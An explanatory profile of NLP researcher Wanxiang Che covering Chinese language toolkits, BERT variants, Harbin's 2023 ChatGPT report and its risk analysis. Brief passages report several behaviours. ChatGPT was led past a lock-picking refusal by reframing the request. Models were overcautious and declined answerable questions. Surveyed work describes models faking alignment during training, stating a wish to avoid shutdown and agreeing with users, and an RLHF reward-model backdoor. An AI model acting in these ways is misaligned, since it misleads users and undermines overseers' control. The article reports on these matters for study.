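# Wanxiang Che (车万翔) on ChatGPT, large language models and alignment

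## Who is Wanxiang Che, and what did his group build before ChatGPT?

Wanxiang Che (车万翔) is a professor at Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) in north-east China. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. He is best known for the Language Technology Platform, a software toolkit for analysing Chinese sentences, and for a family of Chinese language models he built with Yiming Cui and others. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he edited a Chinese-language report in which HIT researchers explained the chatbot.

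### Career and posts

Che has spent nearly all of his career at Harbin Institute of Technology. According to his biography there, he received his bachelor's degree in 2002 and his doctorate in 2008, and rose from teaching assistant to professor, with a spell as a visiting associate professor in Stanford's NLP group. Much of his earlier work was on parsing, which means using a program to work out which words in a sentence depend on which others. The biography lists first places in the contests of CoNLL, a yearly NLP conference, in 2009, 2018 and 2019. The 2018 contest, on parsing raw text in many languages, drew 27 teams.

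Che is vice dean of Harbin Institute of Technology's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, according to a March 2025 university notice and the staff list of the university's School of Artificial Intelligence. The notice was about a lecture he had just given on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open language models (Harbin Institute of Technology, 2025). More than 500 people attended and over 50,000 watched online. According to the staff list, he is also secretary of the Asia-Pacific chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and co-chaired the programme committee of ACL 2025, one of the main conferences in the field.

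Che does his research at HIT-SCIR, where he is also vice director. SCIR used to stand for Social Computing and Information Retrieval and now stands for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics. Harbin Institute of Technology's *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021) has the new name in its title and the old one in its text. The name of Che's own group, LA, stood for "language analysis" for years, and Harbin Institute of Technology also lists the group as "language agents".

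Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) built the Chinese models with iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company with which it runs a joint laboratory called HFL. In January 2026, HIT announced that HFL had won the IEEE Signal Processing Society's best paper award for 2025.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the trouble with Chinese words

A pretrained language model is a neural network (in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters) that has first practised on large amounts of raw text. BERT, the Google model that the Harbin group adapted, practises by filling gaps. A program hides about 15% of the pieces of a text. The network reads what remains on both sides of each gap and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing piece. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower this quantity:

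$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here M is the set of hidden positions, x_i is the true piece at position i, and x̃ is the text with its gaps. L is small when the network gives the true pieces high probability. The original text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything and the training set can be as large as the supply of text. *A brief history of pre-trained models* points out that older methods of transferring knowledge between tasks relied on human-annotated data.

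In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer to the network and train it further on labelled examples of one task. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. In *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) pretrained on 13.6 million lines of Wikipedia text. One of their fine-tuning datasets, which teaches a model to tell positive texts from negative ones, has only 9,600 training examples.

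Unlike English, Chinese is written without spaces between words, and a word may have one character or several, so a program that works with words has to find them first. This step is called word segmentation. The string 南京市长江大桥 splits naturally into 南京市 ("Nanjing City") and 长江大桥 ("Yangtze River Bridge"). But 市长 is also a word, meaning "mayor", so a program could wrongly split the string into 南京市长 and 江大桥, which reads as a mayor of Nanjing called Jiang Daqiao. Any later step that uses words as its units, such as identifying nouns or people's names, would then start from the wrong words.

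### The Language Technology Platform

Che, Zhenghua Li and Ting Liu described the Language Technology Platform (LTP) in 2010. It did segmentation and the analyses that build on it, so that others would not have to write those programs. According to Harbin Institute of Technology, more than 600 organisations have shared LTP, and its licensees include Baidu and Tencent.

The neural version, which the group presented at a conference in 2021, is N-LTP. Che, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *N-LTP*, illustrate it with the sentence 他叫汤姆去拿外衣, "He told Tom to get his coat". A full analysis has six parts:

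- **Segmentation** finds the words: 他 / 叫 / 汤姆 / 去 / 拿 / 外衣.
- **Part-of-speech tagging** marks each one as a noun, a verb and so on.
- **Named entity recognition** picks out 汤姆 (Tom) as a person.
- **Dependency parsing** links words by grammar, for instance 外衣 (coat) to 拿 (get) as its object.
- **Semantic dependency parsing** links them by meaning. Tom is the one being told and also the one who gets the coat, so one word can have links to two verbs.
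- **Semantic role labelling** works out who did what to whom for each verb.

Most toolkits of the time trained a separate model for each task. N-LTP instead uses one shared encoder, a pretrained network that turns each character i into a list of numbers h_i, with a small decoder for each task on top. The segmentation decoder only computes softmax(W·h_i + b), which converts h_i into probabilities for that character's possible labels. These labels mark where words begin and end. The parsers are more complex because they have to score pairs of words. For semantic dependencies, N-LTP links two words whenever the probability for the pair exceeds 0.5.

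Training a shared model on one task can make it worse at another. To counter this, the group used distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They first trained six single-task models as teachers, then trained the shared model on both the teachers' predictions and the human labels. The weight on the human labels, λ, rose steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model relied mainly on the teachers at first and on the human labels by the end. To keep large datasets from crowding out small ones, the group also sampled each dataset in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.75, so a dataset 16 times as large as another was sampled only 8 times as often.

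Che and colleagues compared the result with Stanza, a multilingual toolkit that covers four of the six tasks in Chinese. The F scores, out of 100, combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Task | Stanza | N-LTP, separate models | N-LTP, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word segmentation | 92.40 | 98.55 | 99.18 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 98.10 | 98.35 | 98.69 |
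| Named entity recognition | 89.50 | 95.41 | 95.97 |
| Dependency parsing | 84.98 | 90.12 | 90.19 |
| Semantic dependency parsing | – | 74.47 | 76.62 |
| Semantic role labelling | – | 79.23 | 79.49 |

The separately trained models already had most of the lead over Stanza, so sharing one model explains only a little of it. Che and colleagues claim a large margin on all four common tasks, which overstates the lead in part-of-speech tagging. In a second test, against the best specialised system for each task, the shared model came first on five tasks but clearly lost on semantic dependency parsing, scoring 75.76 against 80.38. Joint training had slightly lowered its score on that task, from 76.27 for the separately trained version. Che and colleagues attribute the loss to the many tricks used in the rival system.

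The practical case for sharing looks stronger to me than the accuracy case would suggest.

The shared model processed 10,000 sentences from the *People's Daily* 4.3 times as fast as separate models did. It used half as much memory as Stanza, even though it performed six tasks and Stanza performed only four.

### BERT-wwm: hiding whole words

Google's Chinese BERT treats each character as one piece, so it needs no segmentation to read a text. It does suffer from ignoring words during training. Take a sentence that Cui, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing*, use as their example:

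使用语言模型来预测下一个词的概率。
"Use a language model to predict the probability of the next word."

With □ for a hidden character, the original BERT might see this:

使用语言□型来□测下一个词的概率。

The first gap is nearly free. The network sees 语言 (language) and then 型, and the only likely character between them is 模, which completes 模型 (model). In the same way 测 gives away 预测 (predict). The network can do well by remembering which characters go together, without much attention to what the sentence means. Whole word masking, an idea that BERT's own developers had introduced for English, hides every character of a chosen word:

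使用语言□□来□□下一个词的概率。

Now the network has to infer from the rest of the sentence that a model is predicting something. The group used LTP, the older toolkit, to identify word boundaries in the training text, although the newer model still processes single characters.

Cui and colleagues thought of this as a patch for BERT. They trained Google's Chinese model for another 200,000 steps, and users only had to swap one model file for another. On CMRC 2018, a test in which the model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the best exact-match score in ten runs rose from 70.0% to 70.5%. On a harder set of questions from the same source, it rose from 18.6% to 21.0%. Baidu's rival model ERNIE did slightly better on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another (78.6% against 78.2%) but much worse on a reading test in traditional characters (71.9% against 82.8%). The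 group found that common traditional characters were missing from ERNIE's vocabulary.

These gains from the masking itself are small, and later work outside the group gives some reason not to overrate them. In *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) trained three Chinese models at Tencent and Fudan University, one that masked characters, one that masked words and one that did both. After fine-tuning on sentence-level tasks, the three performed about equally well. Whole-word masking also depends on the word segmenter, and Cui and colleagues warned that segmentation may get worse in specialised text such as law, which would make the model worse too. Other developers still adopted the method. *ChineseBERT* (2021) combined whole-word and single-character masking, and again used LTP to find the words.

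### MacBERT: correcting words

Whole word masking left another oddity of BERT in place. The symbol that marks a gap fills the pretraining texts and then never appears again, because the texts in fine-tuning and in real use have no gaps. MacBERT, which the same core team published in 2020, does away with the symbol. It puts a similar word in place of the chosen one:

使用语法建模来预见下一个词的几率。

Here 语言 (language) has become 语法 (grammar), 模型 (model) has become 建模 (modelling), 预测 (predict) has become 预见 (foresee), and 概率 (probability) has become 几率 (chance). The sentence still reads almost like Chinese, and the network has to restore the original words. The name is short for "masked language modelling as correction" because the network corrects words instead of filling gaps.

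The details are close to BERT's. The program selects 15% of the words, sometimes up to four in a row. It replaces 80% of these with similar words and 10% with random ones, and leaves 10% alone. In the second exercise, the network must tell whether two consecutive sentences are in the right order, which is harder than BERT's task of judging whether one sentence really follows another.

The table shows exact-match scores on the test sets of CMRC 2018 and DRCD, the reading test in traditional characters. Each cell gives the best of ten runs, with the average in brackets. "Ext" means that the group trained the model on 5.4 billion words instead of Wikipedia's 0.4 billion, as they also did for MacBERT. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a more thorough training procedure.

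| Model | CMRC 2018 | DRCD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.0 (68.7) | 82.2 (81.6) |
| BERT-wwm | 70.5 (69.1) | 82.8 (81.8) |
| BERT-wwm-ext | 71.4 (70.0) | 83.6 (83.0) |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext | 72.6 (71.4) | 85.6 (85.2) |
| MacBERT-base | 73.2 (72.4) | 89.5 (88.7) |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | 74.2 (72.4) | 89.6 (88.9) |
| MacBERT-large | 74.8 (73.2) | 91.7 (90.9) |

On DRCD, MacBERT's base version nearly matches a much larger RoBERTa. MacBERT's advantage is smaller on other datasets. Averaged over all eight, MacBERT-large scored 87.18 and the large RoBERTa 86.79. On sentence classification, the models were already so accurate that there was little room for improvement. When Cui and colleagues went back to using the gap symbol instead of similar words, the average fell to 86.88.

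Their most telling experiment compared four ways of filling the gaps. Similar words worked best, and even random words, which make nonsense of a sentence, worked better than the gap symbol. This supports the group's view that the mismatch between pretraining and later use did real harm. Still, the first four rows of the table suggest that BERT gained more from extra text and longer training than from hiding whole words.

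### From tools to a textbook

Che gave a tutorial called "Pre-training Models: A New Paradigm for NLP" in October 2019 and lectured under the same title in December 2020. Che and Liu (2022) made the argument in print in *自然语言处理新范式* ("A new paradigm of natural language processing"), published that April, more than half a year before ChatGPT. They wrote that pretrained models such as BERT and GPT had improved nearly every language task and had matched or passed human scores on some datasets. They expected the field to move towards greater scale and "homogenization", with the same kind of model serving ever more tasks. They also expected models to draw on images, physical action and social interaction, which they thought would pave the way to general artificial intelligence.

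Che, Jiang Guo and Yiming Cui also published the textbook *Natural Language Processing: A Pre-trained Model Approach* (自然语言处理:基于预训练模型的方法) in 2021. That July, Che taught a summer-school course in Beijing with the same title. The book starts with the basics of language processing and deep learning, then covers word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) and models such as BERT and GPT. It is for students and engineers who already know some machine learning, and it includes code so that they can build the models themselves.

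## How did the 2023 Harbin report explain ChatGPT, its alignment and its risks?

In *ChatGPT 调研报告* ("ChatGPT Research Report"), Che, Yang and colleagues (2023) explained how ChatGPT worked, what people might use it for and what could go wrong. The report is dated 6 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released the chatbot, and is marked "for internal reference only", although a copy is available on a third-party website. Teachers and students at Harbin Institute of Technology's NLP institute wrote it. Che edited the whole text and co-wrote two of its seven chapters. The first, with Muyun Yang, Weinan Zhang and four others, covers ChatGPT's background, strengths and risks. The last, with Ming Liu, is about the future of the field. Other members of the institute wrote the chapters in between, including the technical account of how OpenAI aligned the model.

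### A third way to get at knowledge

In chapter 1, Che and colleagues ask what scientific problem ChatGPT solved to become so powerful. Their answer is that it is a new way of storing knowledge and calling it up, the third after databases and search engines. A database keeps facts in tables, and a person who wants one has to write a query in a formal language such as SQL. The internet holds looser material, which people reach by typing keywords. A large language model holds what it has learned in its parameters, and people can simply ask. The chapter has a table that rates all three:

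| Where the knowledge is | Precision of storage | How people get it out | How natural that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational database | High | SQL | Low |
| Internet | Medium | Keywords | Medium |
| Large model | Low | Ordinary language | High |

So with each step, knowledge became easier to ask for but was stored less exactly. Che and colleagues say that knowledge has been stored in models since 2018, when the first GPT and BERT came out. In their view, ChatGPT's contribution was to let people get that knowledge by asking for it.

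One of their own tests fits the idea well. More than 96% of the instructions that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, were in English, and the rest came from about 20 other languages. Serbian was not among them, yet ChatGPT translated Serbian correctly. If ChatGPT was trained on similar instructions, it must have learned Serbian from raw text, and the later training only taught it to use that knowledge on request. The idea fits less well with other abilities the chapter praises, such as creative writing and step-by-step reasoning, because a new story is not already stored in the parameters.

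### From predicting text to giving preferred answers

GPT models predict each piece of a text from only the pieces before it, whereas BERT also uses the pieces after it. A model that does this well writes fluently, but the most likely continuation of a question may be another question, or something false or offensive. OpenAI wanted truthful, harmless and useful answers, so it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

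Weinan Zhang and colleagues, who wrote chapter 2, explain the method through InstructGPT, because OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT in much the same way. OpenAI began with ordinary fine-tuning, using requests that real users had sent to its models and others that 40 hired annotators wrote. The largest group of instructions, 45.6%, asked the model to generate text. This mattered because public NLP datasets mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while most users wanted open-ended writing. According to the chapter on datasets, ChatGPT's supervised fine-tuning needed only about 12,000 to 15,000 examples.

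The next stage turns human preferences into a number. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, the developers put the answers together in pairs, and a person marks the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices. It reads a prompt x and an answer, and outputs a single score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer answer a to answer b:

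$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices.

In the last stage the language model practises against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual notation, training tries to raise this quantity:

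$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here y is the answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and z is text from pretraining. β and γ set the weights of the two added terms. The β term penalizes the model for drifting away from π₀. Without it, the model could learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. The γ term continues training on ordinary text, because otherwise the model gets worse at standard language tasks.

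After the second stage, people no longer need to look at the answers. The reward model can score millions of them, which makes the method affordable, but it also passes any mistakes it learned from the annotators on to the language model.

Che and colleagues trace RLHF to TAMER, a 2008 method for training a program with human evaluations. For years researchers used such methods mainly in games and robotics, and Che and colleagues count the move to text generation among the key breakthroughs behind ChatGPT. Their history leaves out a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of examples, much as in the second stage above. It does include a variant that Anthropic published in December 2022, in which a model ranks answers for harmlessness instead of people.

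### Whose preferences?

Che and colleagues think RLHF eased ChatGPT's problems with safety and bias "to a certain extent" but created other problems. The model learns what its annotators like, so an unrepresentative group of annotators can give it new biases. Annotators also tend to choose longer answers because these look more thorough, which made ChatGPT long-winded.

In the chapter on datasets, Yongdong Xu and two colleagues add that an annotator's mood and personal values can affect the ranking, and that annotators may see a question differently from most future users. These are sensible worries, though neither chapter includes measurements of how large the effects are.

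Some of the faults the report describes come from OpenAI's own list, which chapter 1 repeats. During reinforcement learning, there was no source of correct answers to check against. Training the model to be cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. In supervised training, annotators wrote answers from their own knowledge, which could differ from what the model had learned. A model trained to imitate such answers may learn to state things it has no basis for.

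ChatGPT could also still produce harmful output. On 24 February 2023 the Harbin researchers asked it how to pick a lock, and it refused on the grounds that lock-picking was illegal. They then asked how professional locksmiths do it and got a six-step description, followed by advice not to try. In the same set of tests, ChatGPT invented a scene from the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* in which the frail heroine Lin Daiyu uproots a willow tree.

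The best of these examples is about Lu Xun, the pen name of Zhou Shuren, one of the most famous Chinese writers of the 20th century. Asked whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person, ChatGPT answered that they were two people. In the same reply, it correctly gave Lu Xun's real name as Zhou Shuren, then described another writer called Zhou Shuren with books of his own. When the user objected, ChatGPT repeated its answer. It said the names looked different in writing because one was in traditional characters, and it gave the second man his own year of birth, 1897.

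Che and colleagues label this a factual error and add that the model's prior knowledge is too strong to correct. The second claim is doubtful, because ChatGPT stated the right fact twice but failed to draw the obvious conclusion from it. This also counts against the idea that a user only has to ask for the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, since here the question brought out the fact and the answer was still wrong. The claim about prior knowledge better fits another of their tests, in which they asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 1 cm if pi were 5.3, and ChatGPT still used the real value of pi. Che's group later researched model editing, which means changing single facts in a trained model.

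### Seven risks

Chapter 1 ends with the risks. Che and colleagues trace some of them to the limits of the technology and others to the way people use it, and they call for laws and social norms as well as technical fixes. Their list has seven entries:

| Risk | What worries them | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cheating in exams, academic misconduct, fake news | Tools that detect AI-written text |
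| Misinformation | People act on wrong answers, above all in law and medicine | Checking claims against evidence |
| Privacy | Users reveal personal or state secrets, or the model infers them | Warnings to users, limits on the model's access to private data |
| Harm to users | Violent or sexual output, dependence, loneliness | No specific remedy |
| Harmful speech | Racism, sexism and other bias from the training data | Avoiding it as the model develops, with no method named |
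| Intellectual property | Infringement, and doubt over who owns the output | More detailed rules |
| Monopoly | Only rich companies can afford to build such models | Cheaper training and open-source sharing |

Che and colleagues give detection more space than any other remedy, and conclude that it was not yet good enough. A classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written texts. DetectGPT, from Stanford, needs no training data of its own. It has another model rewrite a passage and measures how much less probable the new version is. AI-written text tends to lose more probability than human text, because the model had already chosen high-probability wording. But the method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services did not provide.

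According to the 2023 Harbin report, some existing methods against fake news should also work on misinformation from chatbots. Methods that look up evidence for a claim might work, but methods that judge a text by its style probably would not, since a model does not write the way a person does. The report also warns that people misled by a chatbot may come to distrust other sources.

The entry on harm to users thoughtfully explains that even people who know they are talking to a program may respond to it socially without noticing, and that some may come to depend on it. That dependence could slow treatment for a person with a mental illness. The entry on harmful speech has less substance. It describes Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users turned racist within a day in 2016, but contains little about prevention. The chapter on evaluation by Muyun Yang and colleagues is more practical. They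 describe a method in which people repeatedly try to fool a program that detects abusive language, and the developers retrain it on the cases it missed. They also cite a test in which about 100,000 prompts, harmless in themselves, often led language models to produce toxic text.

The chapter uses figures to illustrate the risk of monopoly. Training GPT-3 once would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor and cost about $4.6 million at the cheapest cloud prices. An outside estimate from December 2022, when ChatGPT had a million users, put the cost of running it at around $100,000 a day. Businesses that build on such a service also suffer whenever it fails.

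### Control over AI systems

All seven risks concern ChatGPT's output, how people use it or who owns it. The report does not discuss loss of human control over an AI system, either among these risks or in its other chapters. This is a little surprising, because the preface presents ChatGPT as a tool for general intelligence and repeats the view that it was a solid step towards machines with general abilities. For the Harbin researchers, alignment mainly meant getting a chatbot to follow instructions and give answers people would accept.

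Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University also covered the subject that year, presenting the Chinese-language survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023) at a conference in Harbin in August. Xiong bases the case for alignment on two arguments from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, improving themselves and getting more resources. Combined, the two theses suggest that a capable system with the wrong goal could resist attempts to stop it. Xiong concludes that intelligence and goodness have to develop together.

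Xiong divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving the system a training goal that fits human values. Inner alignment means that the system actually pursues the goal it was trained on. The standard comparison for a failure of inner alignment is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many humans choose not to have children. In the worst case, a system that has worked out how its training operates could behave well until training ends and then follow its own goal. Xiong counts RLHF as a method for outer alignment only.

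The two Chinese texts find different faults in RLHF. Che and his co-authors worry about biased annotators and long answers. Xiong reports critics' fear that reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals, and cites experiments in which RLHF made models express more desire to avoid being shut down. In the same experiments, larger models agreed more often with the user's opinions. ChatGPT was instead stubborn about Lu Xun, so RLHF does not consistently make models more agreeable or more stubborn. Xiong also objects that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and that people cannot reliably judge answers to problems too hard for them. The survey proposes that advanced systems should pass a safety evaluation before the authorities license their release.

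The theses are arguments about possible systems, and Xiong acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Timing also explains part of the contrast, because the open letter calling for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 appeared on 22 March 2023, about two weeks after the Harbin report. But Bostrom's paper was from 2012, and the report mentions Anthropic's research on alignment, so the ideas were already available.

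In autumn 2023, Xuebo Liu, Min Zhang and two colleagues at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology published an overview of large models that uses "control" in yet another sense. Its section on making models "safe and controllable" is about controlling what a model writes and protecting it against attackers. One attack they describe hides a trigger in the reward model during RLHF, so that a chosen phrase later steers the model's output. Their research agenda includes checking training data for poisoning, building a platform for safety tests and developing a system to review generated content for ideology. They say that models must have "correct values", and the proposed review system suggests that these include political acceptability. Like the March report, the overview does not discuss systems that resist human control.

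### Huozi, the group's own model

Che's group, HIT-SCIR, has also built open models called Huozi (活字, "movable type"). One of them, *huozi-7b-sft*, has 7 billion parameters and uses the architecture of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. "Sft" stands for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before training the reward model in OpenAI's recipe.

The files for HIT-SCIR's *Huozi 3.0* date from February and March 2024. Version 3.5 followed that September and is the latest listed in SourcePulse's *huozi by HIT-SCIR*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects. HIT-SCIR's *huozi3.5* (2024) works in Chinese and English, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows others to use and change it, including commercially.

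Huozi 3.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text. According to SourcePulse, it has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion at a time, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. SourcePulse also lists improvements in Chinese and English knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

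FriendliAI's *huozi3.5*, a listing by a company that hosts models, gives HIT-SCIR's own Chinese-Mixtral-8x7B as this model's base. Chinese-Mixtral-8x7B is a Chinese adaptation of Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI had released openly, so the Harbin researchers could add Chinese vocabulary and further training without first paying to train a model of that size themselves.

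## What did Che expect ChatGPT to do to university research?

Che expected ChatGPT to make life harder for university researchers in his field. He and Ming Liu gave three reasons in chapter 7 of the March 2023 report. First, large language models already contain the information that word segmentation, part-of-speech tagging and parsing used to supply, so nobody needs to study those tasks separately any more. Second, one model now handles every task, including new ones, which leaves less room for researchers who specialise in a single task. Third, companies have the computing power, users and user feedback, which makes it easier for them to build whole systems. They called this last problem the "AI Matthew effect", after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have, and expected the winner to take everything.

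The claim about segmentation is remarkable coming from Che, whose group had spent more than a decade on LTP, a toolkit for those tasks.

### The poisoned snake

Chapter 6 of the same report has a small test that bears on this claim. Its authors, Dianbo Sui and Cuiyun Gao, gave three chatbots a Chinese tongue-twister and asked them to split it into words:

用毒毒毒蛇毒蛇会被毒毒死吗？
"If you poison a venomous snake with poison, will the poison kill the snake?"

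The character 毒 appears six times. It can be the noun "poison", the verb "to poison", or half of a longer word such as 毒蛇 (venomous snake) or 毒死 (to poison to death). A correct split is 用 / 毒 / 毒 / 毒蛇 / 毒蛇 / 会 / 被 / 毒 / 毒死 / 吗.

ChatGPT twice produced 毒毒, which is not a word, and described it as an adjective or adverb. YouChat, a chatbot that draws on search engines, did not follow the instruction and instead explained that most venomous snakes survive their own venom. Perplexity AI, which also uses web search, simplified the sentence before splitting it. Sui and Gao concluded that no system could yet segment correctly.

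One tongue-twister is weak evidence, and Sui and Gao give no result for LTP or any other dedicated segmenter. Still, when asked, ChatGPT could not produce the information that chapter 7 says it has. YouChat's reply is evidence on the other side, because it got the gist of the sentence without splitting it, and the gist is what most users want. Segmentation was usually a step towards something else, such as translation, so few people will miss it if a model can translate without it.

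Chapter 1, which Che also co-wrote, is more cautious. It says that a small fine-tuned model may still be the better choice for labelling tasks with enough training data, because it costs less to run and these tasks don't need a large model's knowledge.

Che returned to the question as corresponding author of *Large language models meet NLP* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that first appeared online in May 2024. It asks whether large models have already solved the traditional tasks. The survey points out that some models beat older fine-tuned systems without any extra training data, but its comparison of methods also shows why people still train models for particular tasks. The table below gives the ratings from Qin and colleagues' 2025 draft, where more plus signs mean a better result.

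| How people use the large model | Training cost | Accuracy | Generalization to other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | $0 | + | +++ |
| Instructions with a few examples | $0 | ++ | ++ |
| Training a small set of parameters | $10 to $1,000 | ++ | ++ |
| Training all parameters | Over $1,000 | +++ | + |

The ratings, which are rough and draw on three earlier papers, suggest that training for one task still improves accuracy but reduces flexibility. The survey also cites a study of sentiment in software developers' writing. Large models had the advantage there when training data was scarce, but showed limitations compared with smaller fine-tuned models when it was plentiful. So "no longer needed" was too strong a claim about specialised models, though it may well be right about new research on segmentation.

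### Specialists lose their subject

Researchers outside China described a similar shock. In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers, none of them at a Chinese institution. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. A week after ChatGPT came out, people at one of the field's main conferences were asking whether that conference would be the last. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that ChatGPT had wiped out entire types of research, whereas a rival's paper would normally wipe out a single project.

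Some researchers felt the shock earlier. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. By this account, a good part of the change that Che and Ming Liu attribute to ChatGPT had happened more than two years before its release.

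Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta that she was not worried, because she did not think anyone had solved language. Che and his co-authors are also more optimistic in parts of Chapter 1 of the Harbin report, where they suggest using ChatGPT to write code, to collect examples for tasks that have no labelled data, and to improve small models in areas where ChatGPT does better, such as keeping summaries faithful to the facts.

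Later in 2023, Che and 22 co-authors published a 43-page article in the Chinese journal *Scientia Sinica* on how large language models affect NLP, covering challenges, opportunities and future directions. Che is listed first, but the order is alphabetical and does not indicate that he led the work.

### Does the winner take everything?

The Matthew effect comes partly from money, since training a large model costs millions of dollars, and partly from users. According to Che and colleagues, OpenAI can use feedback from real users to keep improving ChatGPT's alignment. A better chatbot attracts more users, who supply more feedback. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months. No university laboratory had anything comparable, and cheaper chips would not close that gap.

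But the report's own list of models shows that universities could still work on large language models. Tsinghua University had released GLM-130B, an open model with 130 billion parameters. Fudan University's NLP laboratory had launched the chatbot MOSS on 20 February 2023, two weeks before the report. Meta's LLaMA and the multilingual BLOOM were also open, so researchers could study and adapt models they could never have afforded to train.

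Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta that the barrier to entry had become both lower and higher. So little is known about how these models work that people can make discoveries just by testing them, without detailed knowledge of neural networks, but the tests take a great deal of computing power. Beltagy compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, an expensive machine that physicists need to advance their field. His institute built a fully open model, OLMo, in 2024.

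When Che lectured on DeepSeek on 28 February 2025, companies still led the field, but DeepSeek had published its R1 model for others to use, along with smaller models distilled from it. Harbin Institute of Technology reports that Che counted the open and distilled models among DeepSeek's core contributions. This fits half of the prediction, because companies did build the strongest systems. But some of them then gave their models away, and Che's group built its own Huozi 3.5 on one of these models.

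Che and Ming Liu write about academia in general, not China in particular, and the American researchers had the same complaint. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas said that one of his graduate students had considered dropping out because the important work might be happening in industry.

Chapter 1 mentions that the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan listed NLP among its key technologies, and it quotes the science minister's praise for ChatGPT in February 2023. Che and his co-authors thought such technology might become a national priority. The 2023 overview from Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus goes further, calling large models a focus of global technological competition and considering which research directions suit China.

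### What was left to study

Che and Ming Liu respond to the three pressures with a research agenda to improve ChatGPT, understand why it works, and put it to use.

Che and Ming Liu first propose making ChatGPT more reliable. It generated false information and had no information about events after 2021. Search results could help with both problems, although Microsoft's new Bing, which used them, still made factual errors. Che and Liu also see a conflict between reliability and creativity, because a model limited to established facts cannot invent a story. They suggest letting the user choose which to favour. They also want models that need less human labelling, which would be easier to adapt to particular industries.

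Another goal is better performance in languages other than English. Chapter 7 repeats that over 96% of InstructGPT's instructions were in English, a figure chapter 1 uses to show how well ChatGPT generalises to Serbian. The two uses are compatible, but the figure doesn't cover the much larger pretraining data. Che and Ming Liu admit they do not know how much multilingual data ChatGPT had.

Good translation would not be enough either. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India described a popular plan to have models work in English and translate the results. A mathematics problem about John and Mary dividing a key lime pie would come out in correct Hindi, she told Quanta, but most people in India have never heard of key lime pie.

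In the part on understanding models, Che and Ming Liu raise a question about design. GPT uses one network to read the prompt and write the answer, while Google's T5 reads with an encoder and writes with a decoder. According to Che and Liu, GPT learns from all the data in each training batch and T5 from only half, and GPT's design fits twice as many layers into the same memory. But GPT reads the prompt in one direction only, so they think it understands the prompt less fully. They would like a design that is both efficient and good at understanding. They also ask for automatic ways to judge answers, because human judges are slow and inconsistent, and for an explanation of why abilities such as step-by-step reasoning appear.

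On the practical side, they want models that suit fields like finance and medicine, models that learn from a user's past conversations, and cheaper ways to train and run them.

The Matthew effect hinders some of this agenda. OpenAI did not publish the models behind GPT-3 or ChatGPT, so outsiders could hardly improve them and could study them only by sending in questions. Rogers called experiments on GPT-3 "product testing for free". McCoy argued that researchers should work on systems whose training data they can see. The agenda's practical items suited a university better, and Harbin pursued several. In the DeepSeek lecture, Che presented his faculty's models for programming and herbal medicine, a mental health system and a platform for medical consultations.

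### Sums and proofs

Che and Ming Liu also wanted better symbolic reasoning, meaning arithmetic and logic. They wrote that ChatGPT could not handle even slightly complicated problems, and they attributed this to a natural limitation of generative language models.

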